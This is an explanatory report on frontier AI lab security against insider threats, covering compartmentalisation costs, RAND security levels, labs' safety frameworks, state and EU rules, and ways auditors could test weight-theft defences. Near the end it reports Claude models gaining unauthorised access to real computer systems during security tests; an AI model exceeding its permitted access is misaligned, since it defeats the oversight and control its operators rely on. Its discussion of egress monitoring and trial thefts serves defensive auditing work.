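Secrecy slows research because useful ideas often come from combining the work of different teams. In the best-known example, only staff cleared for OpenAI's o1 project could discuss the model while it was being developed, a practice called "information tenting", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is ramping up security*. A person familiar with the policy told the *Financial Times*, as Maginative reported, "You either had everything or nothing." OpenAI later refined the system. City AM's *OpenAI’s security crackdown signals new AI battle* says tenting frustrated some teams and slowed collaboration, but none of these accounts measures the delay.

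Adding compartments can quickly increase the work of passing information between them. Ten compartments form 45 pairs. If each pair exchanges two questions a week and each answer takes two hours to write and check, the lab spends 180 hours a week on answers, more than four full-time jobs. Five compartments form only ten pairs, which would take 40 hours a week. At ISL5, where staff can't belong to two top compartments, a researcher who would have noticed a connection between two projects may never hear about one of them.

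Monitoring at the higher levels also covers staff's private lives. An ISL4 lab looks for insider threats by comparing door records, travel, unusual meetings, and the content and timing of messages. It reviews some social media posts, searches people as they leave secure areas, and requires staff with access to the most sensitive insights to report relationships that could expose them to pressure. At ISL5, staff with that access may have to live on site.

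These measures can weaken the cooperation they rely on. An employee who expects punishment for a risky relationship may hide it, which makes blackmail more effective. Someone worried about safety may avoid a whistleblower channel if the company reads their messages. Honest reports also have limits because a recruiter can pretend to be anyone, including a person who shares the employee's ideals, as RAND pointed out in 2024.

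RAND's experts broadly agreed on the measures at ISL1 and ISL2, and on the need for compartments and good personnel security. They disagreed sharply about measures that would harm productivity and company culture. They generally didn't deny the need for strong security or the disruption it would cause, but they differed over whether the secrets were valuable enough to justify that disruption.

A simple calculation shows why they could reach different answers. Suppose ISL4 slows a lab's research by 10%, or 1.2 months of progress a year, and a major theft would erase a six-month lead. If the lab values a month of progress and a month of lead equally, ISL4 is worthwhile only if it cuts the yearly chance of such a theft by at least 20 percentage points (1.2 ÷ 6 = 0.2). If the lead is two years, five points are enough. Nobody has measured the slowdown or the reduction in risk, and the calculation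 leaves out any harm to people outside the lab if a dangerous method spreads. Still, it supports strict protection for a few insights that competitors are unlikely to discover soon, and lighter rules for those that will lose their value within weeks.

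## What labs have promised, what law requires and how it is checked

Outsiders can't see how well a lab applies the controls described earlier, so they depend largely on what it publishes. Most leading developers have a safety framework, a document setting out which dangers would lead the company to add safeguards or security. Bengio and colleagues counted 12 companies that published or updated one in 2025, and noted that most measures of this kind were still voluntary. American states have begun to turn parts of these frameworks into legal duties.

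### Anthropic's exclusion of some insiders

Anthropic calls its current set of stronger protections ASL-3, for AI Safety Level 3, which is not the same as RAND's level 3. At first, the ASL-3 security standard explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders" from its scope. On 14 May 2025, about a week before activating the standard, Anthropic extended the exclusion to all insiders working for a state and to all "sophisticated" insiders, meaning those who have or can request access to systems that process the weights. This excluded the employees best placed to steal weights, though Anthropic (2026) describes the change as a minor revision to a footnote.

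The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives the reasoning. ASL-3 partly addresses the danger that a model helps people make chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic expected this danger to come from large numbers of people using a model without its safeguards. It thought a universal jailbreak, a method of defeating the safeguards on almost any question, was more likely to cause that than theft. Few employees could steal the weights, so Anthropic thought these employees added little to the risk.

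That argument is based on the number of possible thieves and leaves out the people who could use the weights after a theft. If one employee published a stolen copy, anyone with suitable hardware could run it without safeguards, which is the outcome Anthropic feared. The argument is stronger if an employee sells the weights to a single buyer.

In 2025, Anthropic argued that its models didn't warrant protection against sophisticated insiders. Nine months later, in a February 2026 risk report, it still excluded these insiders, but now because stopping them "requires security investments beyond what we've currently achieved".

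Anthropic also rewrote the whole policy in February. The version that took effect on 8 July 2026 separates the company's own plans from its recommendations for the industry. Anthropic plans to keep protections at least as strong as ASL-3. For models that can automate AI research, it recommends that all developers reach roughly RAND's level 4 and prevent even their chief executives from misusing the models to cause a catastrophe. It doesn't promise to do this alone because it argues that if careful developers paused while others continued, the least careful would determine how fast AI advances. However, it promises to delay development if it is clearly in the lead, or if all its competitors have strong protections that it lacks.

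Anthropic's plan for insiders relies on detection. Its "eyes on everything" goal is to log all critical AI development work and use AI to search the logs for worrying behaviour by staff or models. The plan is part of a public roadmap of goals that Anthropic says are not hard commitments, so no firm promise has replaced the protection it gave up in 2025. In August 2026, its after-the-fact monitoring of AI use still didn't cover every employee or all work on sensitive machines.

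Anthropic has shown that it will delay a model over security. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, reported that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, might extend the delay if progress was unsatisfactory by January. The delay was mainly meant to strengthen safeguards against unauthorised hacking, so it is little evidence of how well the company protects itself from its own staff.

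### How the other labs' promises compare

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework requires safeguards that can withstand malicious people inside as well as outside the company, according to *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*. The framework also requires extra security during development for any model that reaches or is likely to reach "Critical" ability in an area that OpenAI tracks, even if OpenAI never releases it. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a 2026 essay on lab security, describes this rule as unusual. OpenAI appears to have applied it in 2026 when it paused some internal work with Astra.

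One objection in the essay is that OpenAI gives few details of the extra security. Some internal models might also never trigger the rule because nobody tests them. For example, a research team might remove the safeguards from a released model for an experiment, and the altered version could be more dangerous than the original but not get a full evaluation.

Of the five frameworks in the table, only Google DeepMind's, from September 2025, ties its main thresholds to RAND's levels. It recommends level 2 for models that could give serious help with weapons or hacking, level 3 for models that greatly speed up AI research, and level 4 for models that could automate that research. xAI's framework, from August 2025, aims to stop a motivated attacker without state backing. Meta's, from February 2025, limits access to high-risk models to a core research team.

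| Company and framework | Security level | Insiders | What it protects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Its own ASL-3; RAND's level 4 as an industry recommendation | ASL-3 excludes sophisticated insiders and those working for a state | Mainly weights, with some limits on training techniques |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Its own safeguards for "High" and "Critical" abilities | Covered in general terms | Models, including some that stay internal |
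| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | RAND's levels 2 to 4, depending on the model | Covered from level 3, by RAND's definition | Mainly weights |
| xAI, August 2025 | Enough to stop motivated non-state attackers | No separate commitment | "Critical model information" |
| Meta, February 2025 | No RAND level | Access limited to a core team for high-risk models | Models |

The last four frameworks date from before California began requiring large developers to publish one, so the companies have probably revised them since.

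None of these versions sets a security level for algorithmic insights. Anthropic has published the most on the subject. In 2024 it described a non-binding plan to restrict access to training techniques and settings by employee role. Until July 2026 it promised to show its unredacted risk reports to all staff with regular clearance. It now promises to show them to at least 200 employees, saying that the company was growing and that some of the information was sensitive enough to restrict to smaller groups. This protects insights better, but fewer employees can now notice if the public version omits something important.

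### Whether leading labs are near RAND's level 3

In May 2025 Thiergart estimated that most leading labs were finishing level 2 and moving towards level 3. She thought a few might have started on level 4, while some were much further behind. She also said that no lab states its level publicly. As leader of a task force that includes lab security staff, she was well placed to judge, but outsiders can't check her estimate. A year later, *Closing the AI Security Gap* put the companies broadly at level 3 but did not assess them against each of RAND's requirements. In December 2026, two unnamed sources told the *Financial Times* that OpenAI and Anthropic were at or just below level 3. These estimates may rest on some of the same sources, because few people know the labs' security in detail.

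A lab can exceed RAND's level 3 in its protection against hackers and still fall short of it in protection against its own staff. Anthropic's own statements fit level 3 poorly, because that level includes protection against insiders and Anthropic says it can't yet stop those with the most access. But it has some protection that RAND doesn't require until level 4, such as staff computers that run only programs Anthropic has approved in advance. *Closing the AI Security Gap* also counts Anthropic's egress limits as progress towards level 4, though Anthropic enforces them through its network and RAND requires a lab to enforce them in hardware.

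The same essay cites Anthropic's mistakes in spring 2026 as signs of weak basic security. They exposed no weights, so they don't disprove an estimate of WSL3, but one of them raises doubts about how well Anthropic monitors insiders. In that case, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, which summarises the company's August account, a few contractors at data-labelling firms exploited a flaw to get an API key and used it to reach models outside their assigned work. The route stayed open for several weeks and gave access to Claude Mythos Preview for about two of those weeks. This is probably the unauthorised use that Bloomberg reported in April.

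Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning about it. But it learned from an outside tip, so its own monitoring had apparently missed contractors misusing their access for weeks.

### What the law requires

| Rule | When it applies | Duties on weights or insiders | Outside check |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice for general-purpose AI | Now, to companies that signed it | Protect against insider threats; describe all security measures to the EU's AI Office | The AI Office |
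| California's SB 53 | Since January 2026 | Publish and follow a framework that covers the security of weights and the risks of internal use | No compulsory audit |
| New York's RAISE Act | From 1 January 2027 | Nearly the same as California's | No compulsory audit |
| Illinois's SB 315 | From the start of 2027 | Similar to California's and New York's | Annual independent audit from 2028 |

The EU's code deals with insiders most directly. Its security appendix covers theft and sabotage by AI models as well as by people, and calls for background checks on staff and contractors who could access unreleased weights. Companies use the code to show they comply with the EU's AI Act. Companies that don't sign it, such as Meta, which declined in 2025, must show compliance in another way.

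SB 53 requires large developers to describe how they secure unreleased weights against unauthorised changes or transfer by "internal or external parties". That clause covers malicious staff but doesn't mention source code or training methods.

California and New York also make developers follow the plans they publish, but *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* points out that neither state sets a minimum standard for those plans. This rewards vague promises. If a lab promises two-person approval for every copy of its weights, a single unapproved copy breaks its plan, but it would be much harder to show that a lab had broken a promise of "appropriate access controls". Anthropic covers its SB 53 duties in documents separate from its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, so breaking that policy would not necessarily break the law.

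The rules on reporting incidents differ more. In California, developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. But the theft of weights counts as such an incident only if it results in death or injury. Under the EU's code, a company has five days to report a serious security breach, including the removal of weights. If an engineer copied a model's weights to a personal drive and nobody had yet been hurt, the lab might have to tell the EU's AI Office but not California.

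Illinois will be the first state to require annual independent audits of large developers, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). How much the audits reveal about insider risk will depend on what the auditors test. If they only compare a lab's conduct with its own framework, a lab with a vague framework will pass easily.

The federal government has set earlier deadlines, but they rest on voluntary commitments. Reuters reported on 3 December 2026 that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which now owns xAI, had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls are due a month later, by 31 January 2027.

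It is unclear from the timetable whether any of these measures will cover leaks by insiders. "Internal controls" could include limits on who can copy weights, or could mainly cover how a company approves a new model. An internal safety team might have no authority over staff access or the tools employees use.

### The SL5 standard

Thiergart and colleagues' draft standard for level 5, published in March 2026, gives auditors something more specific. It adapts SP 800-53, NIST's catalogue of security controls, which leaves some details for each organisation to decide. For example, the catalogue's control on dual authorisation requires two people to approve certain commands but lets the organisation choose which. Under the draft, labs should focus on operations that involve the most capable models or the keys protecting them. A lab that already follows the catalogue can therefore see what it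 would have to add.

The draft covers model weights, as well as research and software that could help an adversary build a comparable model. It sorts staff into five sensitivity levels, with stricter vetting and closer monitoring at each higher level. Labs would also need an insider-threat programme that brings together security, legal and personnel staff. NIST includes personnel staff because some insider crimes follow visible trouble at work, such as repeated conflicts with colleagues.

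Thiergart and colleagues wrote the standard mainly for a lab close to automating its own research, because states would have strong reasons to steal or sabotage its models. In 2025, Anthropic argued that the dangers of such models generally didn't depend on theft, but in 2026 it moved closer to the task force's view by recommending level 4 for these models.

This first version covers only measures that take years to prepare, such as secure buildings and new chip features. Labs are not required to adopt it, but the task force wants them to be able to reach level 5 by 2028 or 2029, and to activate it within six months of deciding to. OpenAI's head of security and Anthropic's deputy head of security contributed, but according to the draft, contributors don't necessarily endorse all of it.

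*A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* describes NIST's draft on AI data centres as a response to the Trump administration's AI Action Plan. *AI Integrity* (2026) proposes that NIST also write voluntary security standards for the leading developers, including multi-party authorisation and monitoring for insider threats. A shared standard would let auditors compare labs instead of judging each one by the wording of its own commitments.

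### What an auditor could test

An auditor can start by checking who has access to the weights. The lab's own list may be out of date, so it is better to use the storage system's record of every account that can read the files, then match each account to a current employee. This could reveal accounts of people who have left, or a service account whose password a whole team knows. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* recommends that labs tell regulators roughly how many people have each kind of access. The count includes people who can reach the weights of retired but still capable models, whom a lab might otherwise forget.

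The auditor can check egress logs by comparing the total data that left the protected servers with the total in approved transfers. Suppose the servers sent out 100 terabytes in three months and approved transfers account for 99. The remaining terabyte is only 1% of the traffic, but it could hold a whole trillion-parameter model.

A trial theft tests several controls together. The lab creates a dummy file of random numbers, as large as the real weights and with the same protection. An employee working with the auditor tries to steal it, perhaps by sending small pieces through an approved connection or by copying it to a storage drive. The security staff on duty don't know about the test. The auditor records how much data gets out before an alarm goes off and how long it takes someone to act on it. Anthropic's 2024 plans already included simulated insider attacks and fake weights as decoys,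 so labs could run such a test.

A lab that stops 20 out of 20 such attempts could still be missing one in eight. If it misses a share *m* of them, and the trials are independent, the chance that it stops all 20 is (1 − *m*)²⁰, which stays above 5% until *m* reaches about 14%. Showing with 95% confidence that it misses no more than 1% would take about 300 trials, with every attempt stopped. In either case, the results would apply only to the methods the auditor tried.

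An auditor can check for unapproved tools by comparing the lab's list of approved AI services with its network records, the browser extensions on staff laptops and employees' expense claims. The auditor can also paste dummy research notes into an unapproved chatbot to see whether the lab's data loss prevention (DLP) system reacts. These checks would miss anything on a personal phone.

Paperwork can show that a lab has a rule, but not that anyone applies it. A letter to Anthropic from the Office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, describes an example involving AI models rather than staff, in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during security tests. The earliest case happened in April 2026, but Anthropic began reviewing its records of the tests only on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure. An auditor who asked in June whether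 Anthropic kept records would have found no problem, and would have learned more by asking when someone had last read them.

A lab can also be wrong about its own safeguards. The Next Web reports that Anthropic's August risk report corrected an earlier one. Outside reviewers may catch such errors, but Anthropic's policy requires a full external review only when a report covers models that can automate AI research and redacts information that readers need to judge the risk. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, can also request a review of all or part of a report, but that review may stay private. About once a year, a separate review checks whether the company followed its procedures, but not whether they worked.

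The public will probably see little of what auditors find about insiders. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* recommends giving this information to regulators confidentially, because a malicious employee could use a detailed account of the controls to get around them. Regulators would then need staff who can evaluate the information.

Testing a lab's systems also can't show whether researchers give away ideas in conversation. An auditor could show a sample of researchers ten recent results, ask which ones they are allowed to discuss outside the company, and compare their answers with the lab's labels. If many researchers get it wrong, the lab has a problem that wouldn't show up in its access lists or egress logs.
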